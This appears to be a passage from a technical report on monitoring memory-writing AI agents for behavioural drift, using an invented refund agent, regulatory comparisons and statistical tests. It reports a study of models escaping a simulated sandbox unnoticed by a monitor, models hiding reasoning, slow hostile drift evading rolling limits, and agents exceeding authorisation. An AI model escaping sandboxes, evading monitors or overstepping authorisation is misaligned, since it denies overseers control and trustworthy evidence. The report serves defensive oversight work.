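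The formula also shows why a compliance claim must specify its unit. An agent that complies with probability 0.99 at each step, independently, has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a violation. Bhardwaj tested seven models as financial advisers under a contract, and their average hard compliance ranged from 88% to 100%. These figures average over constraints and turns, so they are not estimates of p. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.6% and still broke nearly two hard constraints per six-turn session, because the monitor logged hard violations without blocking them. No session in the experiments ran beyond 12 turns, so the results do not show how well such contracts work for an agent with months of notes.

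### Which memory changes the approval covers

Tuan and Sanyal's certificate becomes void after any change to the agent's code, model version or formal description of its field. If the shop treated memory the same way, its approval would end when the agent wrote its first note, so the shop has to approve kinds of change instead. The following division is an illustration that nobody has tested as a whole.

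| Change to memory | Effect on the approval |
|---|---|
| A note of the facts and outcome of one case | Covered |
| A general lesson about how to decide cases | Covered once the agent has passed its probes with the lesson loaded |
| A new tool, or a change to the agent's own instructions | Void until someone approves it |
| Notes imported from another agent, or new rules for writing or retrieving notes | Void until someone approves it |

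Tools are treated more strictly because changes to tools and skills did the most harm in SEABench. For lessons, evidence supports testing before acceptance. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), agents proposed changes to their operating instructions, and a gate outside the agent decided which ones to keep. The gate replays earlier cases where it can, and also retests the accumulated rules together. The researchers counted 211 changes that helped with the failure that had prompted them but made the agent worse at a case it had handled before. Task scores were higher with the gate in all 16 comparisons, although only two of the differences were clearly larger than chance would produce.

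Sorting notes by kind will miss some problems. The invoice agent's note that Northgate invoices were always approved could pass as a plain fact, and a hundred accurate notes about generous refunds may together create a habit that no single note describes. The approval therefore needs to limit how many new notes, even covered ones, the agent may add before the next test. It should also lapse whenever a claim fails, whatever kind of note caused the failure.

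### Changes determined in advance in EU and US rules

Regulators have faced a similar problem with products that change after approval. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market and another after any "substantial modification". Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

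These duties would not normally apply to the refund agent. Nannini and colleagues treat customer-service agents as high-risk only if they feed into credit or insurance decisions. For systems that judge creditworthiness, the duties apply from 2 December 2027, according to *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026).

The EU rule suits memory fairly well in one respect, because it allows for some systems to go on learning in use. No provider can list next year's notes in advance, but it could describe the process, including the writing rules, the claims and the tests. It is unclear whether an authority would accept this as a change determined in advance. EU product law is designed for separate events such as a software update, whereas notes accumulate continuously. Nannini and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents,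 and they class memory that gradually shifts an agent's behaviour among the hardest cases. They advise keeping dated copies of the tools, memory and policies, comparing behaviour with the assessed baseline, and reassessing when it drifts past a set threshold. Some measurement is unavoidable anyway, since the definition depends partly on whether a change affects compliance.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and validate them, and their possible effects. After clearance, the maker can make these changes without a new application for each. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) regards these plans as the decisive instrument for adaptive medical systems, because ordinary approval assumes that a product will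 not change.

The FDA's plan is stricter about testing than the EU rule but fits an agent's notes less well. It suits a manufacturer that retrains a model, validates the new version and then releases it. The refund agent's notes take effect as soon as the harness retrieves them, before anyone has validated them. The shop could follow the FDA's plan more closely by testing new lessons and releasing them in weekly batches, but the agent would then repeat some mistakes for up to a week after noting how to avoid them.

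## Setting the drift baseline at staging

A claim limits the agent's behaviour but doesn't describe it. To notice that the refund agent has changed, the shop has to know how the approved agent behaves and how much that behaviour varies when nothing is wrong. It measures both in staging and keeps the record as its baseline. Testers choose probes from the claims, build several memory states, run the probes many times in each state and record what the agent does. They then estimate the normal variation, set limits from it and freeze the result. Each step draws on published work, but no study appears to have run the whole sequence on an agent with writable memory.

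### Choosing the probes

Most of the probes come from the refund claim, because it specifies a behaviour, a set of hard cases and a way to score them. In each run the agent handles one case drawn at random from the set, and testers score the result from the payment record.

Probes are more informative in pairs that differ in only one condition. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used such pairs to identify the language model running behind a coding agent, since a provider could quietly substitute a different one. Both probes in a pair ask for the same small repair to a program. In one pair, the agent's first attempt to run the tests either goes normally or fails with a temporary error, so testers can see whether the agent retries, looks for the cause or starts editing code. In another, a test supplied with the program either agrees with the user's written specification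 or contradicts it. The third pair asks for the repair with or without an instruction to run the tests afterwards.

The researchers kept both results from each pair instead of subtracting one from the other. Subtraction would give zero both for an agent that checks its work in both versions and for one that checks it in neither. The researchers also recorded whether the agent had encountered the planned condition, because an agent that never runs the tests gives no evidence of how it handles a failed one.

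A pair for the refund agent could present the same late return twice, once plainly and once with the customer adding that a staff member had promised an exception. An agent whose notes have made it lenient might refuse the plain request but grant the one that mentions the promise.

With three pairs, Wang and colleagues picked the right model out of 24 in 91% to 99% of attempts, depending on the harness. Leaving out the pair with the contradictory test reduced accuracy the most, by about seven percentage points, which suggests including probes where two sources of guidance conflict. Detecting drift is harder, because two different models probably differ more than one agent does before and after a month of note-taking, and every probe in the study ran in a fresh session without persistent memory. When the researchers added models that their references didn't cover, the method correctly accepted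 only 71% to 76% of samples from models they did cover, and a drift test that flagged a quarter of unchanged agents would be useless.

### Building the memory states

The refund agent writes a note after every case, so a baseline taken with an empty memory is out of date after the first customer. Many safety tests still start with an empty memory, which is easiest for testers. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) similarly contrast a static agent, which a reset returns to its baseline, with an agent that modifies itself and carries changes forward. An empty-memory baseline can be very wrong. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested refused far fewer harmful requests once it had its saved strategies.

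The shop should therefore test the agent in several memory states:

- An empty memory shows what the model, instructions and tools do by themselves.
- A seeded memory is the starting memory listed in the manifest.
- An aged memory is what the agent has written for itself after weeks of simulated customers.
- A stressed memory comes from a history chosen to be difficult, such as a sale season full of late returns and upset customers.

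Testers can't replace ageing by writing a few hundred plausible notes themselves. According to *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, repeated lossy summarising moves stored knowledge away from the truth, and agents can settle into clumsy workarounds. Tester-written notes would contain neither fault. The same paper proposes measuring drift as the distance between numerical representations of the memory and of a trusted record. This is easy in staging, where the testers' complete log of what their simulated customers did can serve as that record. Al-Tawaha and colleagues copied their agents' memory every 200 interactions, which is a workable pattern for ageing because one long history gives several states of different ages.

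A stressed memory belongs in the baseline if its history could happen in an ordinary year and the shop would accept the agent's behaviour after it. If the shop builds a memory specifically to make the agent fail, it should report that result separately, because including it in the normal range would widen the range and hide real drift. Dabas and colleagues point out that scenarios refined to provoke an effect, like theirs, measure how susceptible an agent is rather than how often the problem occurs.

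### Repeating the probes and recording the runs

Testers restore the same copy of the memory before every run and discard whatever the agent writes, so no run affects the next. They need many runs to measure the agent's ordinary variability. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) puts this measurement first because nobody can tell a real change from noise without it.

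Using many cases is better than repeating a few cases many times. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents stay within what users have authorised them to do, with four runs of each task. The overall rate of overstepping had a standard deviation between runs of less than two percentage points for every model. The agents also mostly failed the same tasks each time. When an agent overstepped on a task at all, it did so in 83% to 86% of that task's runs, on average. If the refund agent behaves like this, running 100 cases four times each will provide little more information about its overall rate than running them once. The shop therefore draws a fresh case for each run.

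The record has to include actions. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) describes three agents that all answer a question correctly, one after a single search, one after many searches and one from memory without checking anything. All three would get the same score for correct answers. In *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026), the software company Red Hat describes a tool called AgentTrust, which sets the score for an answer to zero if the record of the run shows that the agent used a tool outside its declared skills or answered without using any tools.

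For each refund run, the shop would store the case, the hash of the memory state, the notes the harness retrieved, each tool call in order with its details, the decision, the payment record and the cost. The retrieved notes are easy to leave out, but nobody can recover them if the retrieval settings change.

### What to measure

The violation rate comes directly from the claim and is the measure the shop cares about most, but violations are rare, so it takes many runs to detect a change in the rate. Other measures can change sooner. The O'Reilly essay suggests three, without giving data on any of them: the paths an agent takes to its decisions, its pattern of tool use and how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

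The pattern of tool use is a distribution, the share of calls that go to each tool. Entropy condenses it to one number:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i. H is zero when the agent uses only one tool and highest when it uses all tools equally. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* warns that neither low nor high entropy is good in itself. Low entropy may mean that the agent is reliable or rigid, and high entropy may mean that it is exploring usefully or failing to settle.

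Entropy can also stay the same when an agent's behaviour changes. Suppose the approved refund agent makes 50% of its calls to look up orders, 25% to check the policy, 12.5% to pay refunds and 12.5% to hand cases to staff, which gives an entropy of 1.75 bits. If the agent later checks the policy half as often and pays refunds twice as often, those two shares swap and the entropy is still 1.75 bits. The shop should therefore store the distribution itself and compare it tool by tool.

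Confidence calibration compares how sure an agent is with how often it is right. To calculate the expected calibration error, testers group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. An agent that reports 90% confidence and is right 91% of the time is well calibrated. If it later reports 97% confidence but is right 85% of the time, it has become overconfident.

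The measure is weakest in the kind of work agents do. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) found an average calibration error of 0.79, where 1 is the worst possible, on a benchmark of tasks that require tools. Nearly half of the answers with low uncertainty were wrong. The six models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better. A decline is hard to detect in an agent that starts out this badly calibrated. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses more of the run by tracking how confidence changes from step to step. In reliable runs, uncertainty tends to shrink as the agent works. The method requires the probabilities the model assigns to its words, which not every provider supplies.

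### AgentAssay and the behavioural fingerprint

Testers can also combine many measures into one list of numbers, a behavioural fingerprint. Unlike the hash of a file, it varies from run to run, so testers compare averages. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, defines a fingerprint with 14 numbers, drawn from six kinds of feature:

- the share of steps that use each tool
- the length, depth and branching of the run
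- the length and complexity of the final output
- the mix of action types, such as reasoning, calling a tool and responding
- whether errors occurred, and how often the agent recovered from them
- the total cost and the average cost per step.

Many of these numbers are correlated. For example, a longer run usually costs more. Bhardwaj therefore reduces the list to the few combinations that account for 95% of the variation. In preliminary experiments with longer fingerprints of 20 to 40 numbers, three to eight combinations were enough.

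The comparison uses Hotelling's T-squared test, which extends the familiar t-test from one measure to several at once:

T² = [n_b n_c / (n_b + n_c)] (f̄_b − f̄_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f̄_b − f̄_c)

Here n_b and n_c are the numbers of runs in the baseline and the current test, f̄_b and f̄_c are the average fingerprints, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature normally varies and which features vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of S gives more weight to a shift in a usually steady feature and avoids counting the same change twice when two features move together. If T² exceeds a critical value, the testers conclude that average behaviour has changed.

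Bhardwaj also gives the number of runs needed in each sample:

n = (d + 1)(z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² / Δ² + (d + 1)/2

where d is the number of combined features, α the accepted false-alarm rate, β the accepted chance of missing a real change, z the corresponding points of the normal distribution, and Δ the size of the change in units of normal variation. Suppose d is 5, α is 5% and β is 10%. A change with Δ = 1, such as one feature moving by a full standard deviation, takes 55 runs. Half that change takes 209.

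The fingerprint needs fewer runs than the violation rate only when the change shows up in several features or moves one of them a long way. By Bhardwaj's formula for comparing two rates, the shop would need about 550 runs in each sample to detect a rise in forbidden refunds from 1.2% to 4% with the same error rates. If the testers added forbidden refunds to the fingerprint and nothing else about the agent changed, Δ would be about 0.18 and the fingerprint test would need roughly 1,650 runs, three times as many. A single wrong payment can look just like a correct one in length, cost and tool use, so the fingerprint should supplement the violation rate, not replace it.

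The experiments cover five models, three kinds of work (online shopping, customer support and writing code) and 7,605 runs, and cost $227 in total. They confirm that normal variation depends heavily on the model. The standard deviation of output length was 19% of the average for Llama-4-Maverick and 62% for Mistral-Large-3.

The main comparison was between fingerprints and ordinary pass/fail tests. The pass/fail tests never detected a change, while the fingerprint test detected one in 86% of comparisons. Bhardwaj calls this 86% detection power, but nobody had introduced a change for the test to detect. Every agent passed every task, and Bhardwaj leaves experiments with deliberate faults for a later version. Some of these detections may therefore be real but unexplained shifts, and some may be false alarms. The paper also reports the figure inconsistently, giving 79% and 80% elsewhere for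 the same methods.

An operator can measure its fingerprint test's false alarm rate by repeatedly splitting the baseline runs from one memory state into two random halves and comparing the halves. With α at 5%, the test should report a change in about 5% of the splits. A much higher share means the test is faulty.

AgentAssay's largest claimed saving, a 100% cut in cost, comes from analysing recordings of earlier runs instead of running the agent again. This can't work for attestation, because old recordings contain no information about notes the agent has written since. AgentAssay's definition of an agent includes instructions, tools, a model and control logic, but no memory.

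### Setting the limit for the refund agent

In this invented example, the shop built five memory states it is willing to approve and ran the agent on 400 hard cases in each.

| Memory state | Forbidden refunds | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2 | 0.5% |
| Seeded | 3 | 0.75% |
| Aged by one simulated month | 4 | 1% |
| Aged by three simulated months | 5 | 1.25% |
| Stressed by a simulated sale season | 10 | 2.5% |

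The obvious method is to pool the results. The 2,000 runs produced 24 forbidden refunds, a rate of 1.2%, so a later test with 400 runs should produce about 4.8. If chance is the only source of variation, the standard deviation is √(400 × 0.012 × 0.988), or about 2.18. Factories often set control limits at three standard deviations from the average. Here the upper limit is 4.8 + 3 × 2.18, or about 11.3, so the alarm goes off at 12 forbidden refunds.

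*Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) explains that such a limit fixes the rate of false alarms and therefore the average time between them. In the textbook case, a result has a 0.27% probability of falling above the upper limit or below the lower one by chance. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025), a study of factory monitoring, notes that this figure assumes independent and normally distributed results. The distribution of small counts is lopsided, so an agent with a true rate of exactly 1.2% would reach 12 in about 0.4% of tests, which would still be acceptable.

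But a live agent has one particular memory, not the pooled memory, and after a sale season its true rate of forbidden refunds may be 2.5%. It should then produce about 10 forbidden refunds in 400 runs, but in about 30% of tests it will produce 12 or more, and the shop would investigate an agent in a state it had approved.

The limit therefore has to include the variation between memory states. Let x̄ be the average count across m states and s the standard deviation of those counts. A limit for a new state from the same population is

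x̄ + k s √(1 + 1/m)

where k is the number of standard deviations, and the square root allows for error in the average. For the five counts, s² is 9.7. Chance within each state accounts for about 4.7 of that, and the remaining 5 or so is the estimated effect of memory. With k = 3, the limit is just over 15, so the alarm goes off at 16. Leaving out the empty state, which the live agent will never return to, gives the same limit.

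But five histories are too few to estimate s reliably. If memory made no difference, counts this uneven would still turn up by chance about 9% of the time. Using the t-distribution to allow for this uncertainty increases the multiplier from 3 to 6.6 and raises the alarm limit to 28. That is 7% of the runs, well above the 5% the shop has promised. The table gives the chance of an alarm under each limit.

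| Alarm at | True rate 1.2% | True rate 2.5% (approved) | True rate 4% (a real decline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.4% | 30% | 88% |
| 16 | under 0.01% | 5% | 53% |
| 28 | almost never | almost never | 0.3% |

With twenty histories and the same spread, the cautious calculation would also give 16. The shop therefore gains more from simulating new histories than from adding runs to the old ones, since extra runs reduce only the variation that comes from chance. The rest of this example uses 16 and assumes the shop has built the extra histories.

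Memory affects the fingerprint test in the same way. If all baseline runs came from one memory state, a large enough test would flag any other approved state as a change. Treating each memory state as a single observation avoids this, but the test then needs more states than it has features. With five features, five baseline states and one live state are too few to estimate the covariance matrix, so the test can't be run.

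*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends a baseline that depends on the type of scenario and the state the agent has accumulated. The shop could keep one limit for ordinary months and a higher one for sale seasons. Two limits would detect decline better than a single wide one, but someone would have to decide in advance what counts as a sale season. Otherwise the shop could excuse a bad result by choosing the higher limit afterwards.

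### Has behaviour changed, and is the claim still met?

The limit of 16 tests only whether the agent behaves differently from the approved one, not whether it still meets the 5% claim. An agent whose rate rises from 0.5% to 3% has changed a great deal but still meets the claim. An agent approved at 4.8% could break the claim after a change too small to detect.

AgentAssay has a useful rule for testing the claim. Testers calculate a 95% confidence interval for the true rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is within the limit and fails if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive and the testers need more runs. All five states in the example pass, even the stressed state, which has 10 forbidden refunds and an interval with an upper end of about 4.5%.

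| Forbidden refunds in 400 runs | Has behaviour changed? | Is the claim still met? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | No alarm | Yes |
| 12 to 15 | No alarm | Undecided, more runs needed |
| 16 to 28 | Alarm | Undecided, more runs needed |
| 29 or more | Alarm | No |

If the agent breaks a claim, the consequence written into that claim applies. If its behaviour changes but still satisfies the claim, the change needs an explanation, and the cause may turn out to be harmless. For the test for change, Bhardwaj sensibly requires that the difference be large enough to matter as well as unlikely to be chance. Otherwise, a test with enough runs would raise an alarm over a trivial difference.

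### When the baseline doesn't fit live use

All these calculations assume that the live agent and its work resemble those tested in staging. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) reports a case in which this assumption failed unintentionally. A system had six specified personas, the characters its agents play. After its developers moved it to a new development environment, three of the six were missing, replaced by three that an AI assistant in the new environment had apparently invented. Comparing the system with its manifest would catch this, and it should also appear as a shift in measured behaviour.

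A gap in the cases is harder to see. If the simulated customers all wrote in English about orders under £100, the baseline is of little use for judging a live agent that handles disputes over £900 in Polish. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), a method for controlling the risk of errors in agents, measures how closely recent runs resemble those used to set its limits. When the resemblance is weak, the system should hold back more often, collect fresh runs or report that current use falls outside what the evidence supports. The refund shop could make such a report by publishing the share of live cases unlike any in staging.

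Some evidence also weighs against borrowing a limit from someone else. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) ran six open models, with 3 to 20 billion parameters, through 500 steps each and recorded when a measure of drift passed 0.20. Only the largest model stayed below that level, finishing at about 0.07. The experiment can't establish how size affects drift, because it included only one model of that size and that model came from a different family than the rest. But the results support the paper's advice to measure when drift passes the limit in each deployment. NBTP, a protocol draft submitted to the IETF as an individual proposal, would go further by requiring an operator without a validated baseline to disclose this and present its results only as signs of deviation.

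The pressure to raise limits usually comes later, once alarms start taking up time. In the factory study, standard control charts would have stopped production far more often than the plant's own rules did, partly because successive measurements were related to each other. The charts were unsuitable there, but from the outside, a shop correcting an unsuitable limit looks the same as one silencing an inconvenient alarm. One safeguard is to publish, with every limit, how often it gives a false alarm in the approved states and how often it would catch a stated decline, so that anyone who relies on the result can see the trade-off. Raising the limit from 12 to 16 cuts false alarms after a sale season from 30% to 5%, but it also cuts the chance of catching a rise to 4% from 88% to 53%.

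### Freezing the baseline and deciding when to replace it

Once the shop has set its limits, it freezes the baseline and gives it a version number. The frozen package includes the manifest, the copied memory states, the probes, all the run records, the scoring software and the limits. If a language model judges any of the answers, the package also includes its exact version. Wang and colleagues also froze the averages and scales they used to standardise each feature, because recalculating them from new data would shift the measurements.

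The shop will eventually need a new baseline, for example after it changes its returns policy, but replacing the baseline too readily is dangerous. Suppose the rate of forbidden refunds rises by 0.3 percentage points a month, and the shop adopts each month's results as its next baseline. On average, the shop would find only 1.2 more forbidden refunds in each test than in the one before, too few to notice among ordinary variation. After a year the rate would be 4.8%, four times the approved rate, and the shop would probably never have had an alarm. Forbidden refunds would almost certainly have reached the original limit of 16 before the rate passed 5% in the thirteenth month.

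*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) generalises this problem into an objection to fixed limits. The researchers simulated groups of agents that learn from one another and store what they learn. Limits fixed at the start soon triggered false alarms over ordinary learning. Limits recalculated from recent behaviour avoided these alarms but also adjusted to a hostile agent that changed slowly enough. The researchers prove, under simplifying assumptions, that rolling limits cannot detect a lasting shift once the recent window contains only data from after the shift. They conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate learning and catch every slow attack.

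An operator can respond by keeping the original baseline alongside a recent one. The recent baseline detects sudden changes and tolerates gradual learning, while the original shows how far the agent has moved in total. Helm and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and whether it answers their objection depends on the measure. Their charts tracked the agents' answers as a whole, which should change as the agents learn. Nothing the refund agent legitimately learns should make it pay more forbidden refunds, so a fixed limit on that rate can stay in place for years without many false alarms. But a good agent may check the policy less often once it has learned it, so its tool use will eventually differ from the original baseline for harmless reasons. For such measures the trade-off remains, because a difference from the original baseline can justify a review but doesn't show whether the change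 is bad.

AEBA, an individual draft on agent behaviour submitted to the IETF (2026), suggests that operators sign a record of every deployment change so that planned changes can be separated from unexplained ones. An abrupt shift in behaviour without such a record before it would raise a signal. This suits a swapped model or tool, but it doesn't help with an agent that drifts gradually through its own notes, because there is no deployment change to record and no abrupt shift to detect.

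Together these points suggest the following rules for replacing a baseline, which remain untested as a set:

1. A named person approves each new baseline and records the reason. The passage of time is not a reason, and neither is a run of alarms.
2. The agent must meet every claim under the new baseline, with the tolerances unchanged. Changing a tolerance means approving the agent again.
3. Testers repeat the full set of memory states, including newly aged ones, instead of adopting recent live results.
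4. The original baseline stays in use, and each test reports the distance from it as well as from the recent one.
5. If the agent moves beyond a total distance agreed at the start, the shop reviews the whole approval, even if every single step was small.

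## Testing the deployed agent against the baseline

Once the refund agent is live, the shop can check its behaviour by running probes on a copy of its current memory and by examining records of its real work. The probes use the same kind of cases as the baseline, so a difference in the results suggests that the agent has changed. The records cover everything the agent does, including things nobody thought to test, but a difference there could also come from a change in the customers.

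### Records of real work

Forbidden refunds might rise in January because the agent has picked up a lenient habit, or because customers are returning Christmas presents late. The records alone can't distinguish these causes, which is why the Enron mailbox experiment needed a second agent without memory.

Hard cases are also rare in live work. If one request in fifty is as hard as the probes, the shop has to wait for 3,000 requests to see 60 hard ones. Staff then have to work out the right decision for each, whereas they already know the right decision for a probe. By then, any wrong refund has gone out.

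Some operators have a second language model read the records and flag suspicious actions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies how well such oversight can work. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

In December, AISI reported that its tests of new models before release suggest monitoring is getting harder (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the technical report behind that post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026) conclude that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than they expected.

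In a study described by a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), models tried to get out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This pre-release version had its safeguards switched off but still refused in 64% of runs. The 45% excludes those refusals, so the model got out unnoticed in at most about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions.

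Reading the agent's reasoning as well may help less than it used to. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models were limited to problems of about six minutes. Deciding on a refund takes far less thought than such problems, so the refund agent's written reasoning could omit whatever decided the case. But the shop doesn't need the reasoning to find a forbidden refund, because staff can check every refund payment against the policy.

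### One probe cycle

With probes, testers don't have to wait for hard cases to come up, and nobody loses money when the agent answers a probe wrong. One cycle for the refund agent could go as follows.

1. The shop copies the agent's memory between two cases, so that it doesn't catch a half-written note, and records the time and the copy's hash.
2. It starts a second instance of the agent from the manifest, loads the copied memory and replaces the real tools with stand-ins. The stand-in for the payment tool records the request and returns the usual confirmation, but no money moves.
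3. The agent handles one case drawn at random from the hard set. Software then restores the copied memory before the next run, as it did for the baseline.
4. Scoring software reads the stand-in's payment record and marks the run as a pass, a violation or void. It also stores the list of notes the harness retrieved.
5. The shop deletes the second instance with everything it wrote. It keeps the results and one untouched copy of the memory, in case it has to trace an alarm.

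The copy contains the same customer details as the live memory and needs the same protection.

Running probes in the live memory would change what the shop is trying to measure, though it would be simpler. The agent writes a note after every case, so 60 probes a day would add 60 notes a day about customers who don't exist. The harness could retrieve those notes when the agent handles real customers' cases. It would also retrieve them during later probes, so the results would increasingly reflect earlier tests. In some memory designs, even reading a note affects later retrieval, because the harness ranks entries partly by how recently it used them.

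A probe tests only the notes that the harness retrieves for it. After three months the refund agent might have 5,000 notes. Sixty runs that retrieve three notes each can test at most 180 of them, or under 4%. If one note records that garden furniture always qualifies for a refund, the shop would learn nothing about that note's effect by repeating a probe about shoes.

Retrieval logs from live work can narrow this gap. The shop can list the notes that real cases used this month but no probe did, then write new probes on those subjects. It also has to run the new probes on the frozen baseline memories to have results to compare against. Notes that neither a probe nor a customer has triggered remain untested until someone brings up the subject.

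### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

At 60 runs a day, a 400-run test takes about a week. With the alarm set at 16 forbidden refunds, the limit calculated in staging, an agent in the approved sale-season state has a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 46% over twelve weekly tests, and rises to 79% over thirty daily tests with the same false alarm rate per test.

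Pooling all the runs so far and testing the growing total every day doesn't solve the problem. An ordinary significance test guarantees its false alarm rate only if the data is tested once, at a sample size fixed in advance. If the shop keeps testing, the result will eventually cross the threshold by chance, even if the agent hasn't changed.

An e-value is an evidence score that allows repeated looks. It is never negative, and if nothing is wrong, its expected value is at most 1. A high score is therefore evidence of a problem. For the refund agent, the shop tests a rate of at most 2.5%, which it measured in the sale-season memory, against the 5% in its claim. The score starts at 1. After each run the shop multiplies it by how much more likely the result is at 5% than at 2.5%:

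violation: 0.05 / 0.025 = 2

pass: 0.95 / 0.975 ≈ 0.974

If the true rate is 2.5%, the average multiplier is 0.025 × 2 + 0.975 × (0.95 / 0.975), which is 1. The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 and can't borrow has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100. So if the shop sets the alarm at 100, the chance that this score ever causes a false alarm is at most 1%, even if someone checks it after every run. For an agent at the ordinary rate of 1.2%, the chance is under four in a million.

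If the true rate is 5%, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

0.05 × ln 2 + 0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.975) ≈ 0.00998

per run. Reaching 100 takes ln 100 / 0.00998, or about 460 runs on average, which is eight days at 60 runs a day. The true average is closer to 485, because the last violation usually carries the score past 100, but that is still eight days. Luck matters a great deal, and in roughly one case in eight the alarm would take more than two weeks.

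The same formula gives the average wait for other rates.

| True rate of forbidden refunds | Average runs before an alarm | Time at 60 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 100 | under two days |
| 5% | about 460 | eight days |
| 4% | about 1,650 | four weeks |
| Below 3.6% | usually no alarm | – |

The test is slow to detect small changes. The shop could test against 4% instead of 5%, which would shorten the wait for an alarm to about 1,180 runs if the true rate is 4%, but lengthen it to about 525 runs if the true rate is 5%. In either version, an alarm is evidence that the rate has risen above 2.5%, not that the agent has broken its 5% claim.

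A long healthy period also makes the test slow to detect a later decline. After a month at 1.2%, the score will typically have fallen far below a billionth, and if the agent then declined to 5%, the score would take about two months to climb back to 100. The shop can avoid this by starting a new score every week while keeping the old ones running, so that a new score starts within seven days of any decline. Each new score adds a chance of a false alarm of up to 1%. That hardly matters for an agent at 1.2%, but for one that stayed at exactly 2.5% all year, the total chance could reach 52%.

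### Runs that share a memory

The 1% guarantee requires that, while the agent is still within its approved range, each run has at most a 2.5% chance of a violation, whatever happened in earlier runs. Independent runs at or below that rate meet this condition, but runs that share memory may not. All the runs in a batch start from the same copy of the memory, and the next day's copy contains nearly all the same notes, so one bad note can cause several violations in one day and more the day after.

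How much this matters depends on whether 2.5% is a ceiling for every approved memory state or an average across them. If it is a ceiling, the guarantee holds, because runs from one copy are independent once that copy is fixed, provided each run uses a freshly drawn case and restored memory. If it is an average, the guarantee fails. An agent could spend a month in a state with a 4% rate, which the shop had accepted because other states were at 1%, and the score would reach 100 in about four weeks on average. The shop would then have to count each memory state as one observation, as it did when setting its limits, and detection would take far longer.

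The ceiling in the refund example is uncertain, because the true rate in the sale-season state could be as high as 4.5%. A cautious shop would run more probes in its worst approved state before relying on the 1% figure.

Reusing cases can also break the guarantee. Suppose the shop picks 60 cases once and repeats them every day, and by chance they include three that the agent always gets wrong. The score will then grow as if the error rate were 5%, even if the error rate across the full set of cases is 2.5%.

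### Two published monitors

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that uses e-values to check a model endpoint. An endpoint is the online service through which a provider runs a model for its customers, and it is a simpler target than an agent.

Stability Monitor sends a fixed set of prompts, 800 requests in all, and converts each short answer into a list of numbers. The full set of answers is the endpoint's fingerprint. To compare fingerprints X and Y, the system calculates an energy distance for each prompt:

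2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

The first term is twice the average distance between an answer from X and one from Y. The other two are the average distances between answers within each fingerprint. The result is zero when the two sets of answers follow the same distribution. The system adds up the results for all prompts, then repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two fingerprints. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose total is at least as large as the original. As new fingerprints arrive, e-value methods combine the p-values into one running measure of evidence.

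Leshin and colleagues tested this on models they hosted themselves. They took a fingerprint every hour, then changed one thing: the model family, the version, the software that ran the model, its numerical precision or its temperature, which controls how random the answers are. They detected every change at the next fingerprint except a small reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 fingerprints to detect. They saw no alarms before the changes or after detecting them, but they don't give a false alarm rate.

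The results from commercial providers are harder to interpret. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of the Kimi-K2 model at one provider, DeepInfra, triggered an alarm, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none. DeepInfra's service may have kept changing, or it may always have varied widely. In December the system flagged a change at another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a failure.

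After each alarm, Stability Monitor adopts the latest fingerprint as its baseline. An attestation programme would have to change this, because the shop needs to keep its original baseline. Every comparison also uses the same baseline fingerprint, so one that happened to be unusual could make many later fingerprints look suspicious. The method can't detect drift in memory because the endpoint has no access to the agent's notes, but it can help the shop check whether the provider has changed the model.

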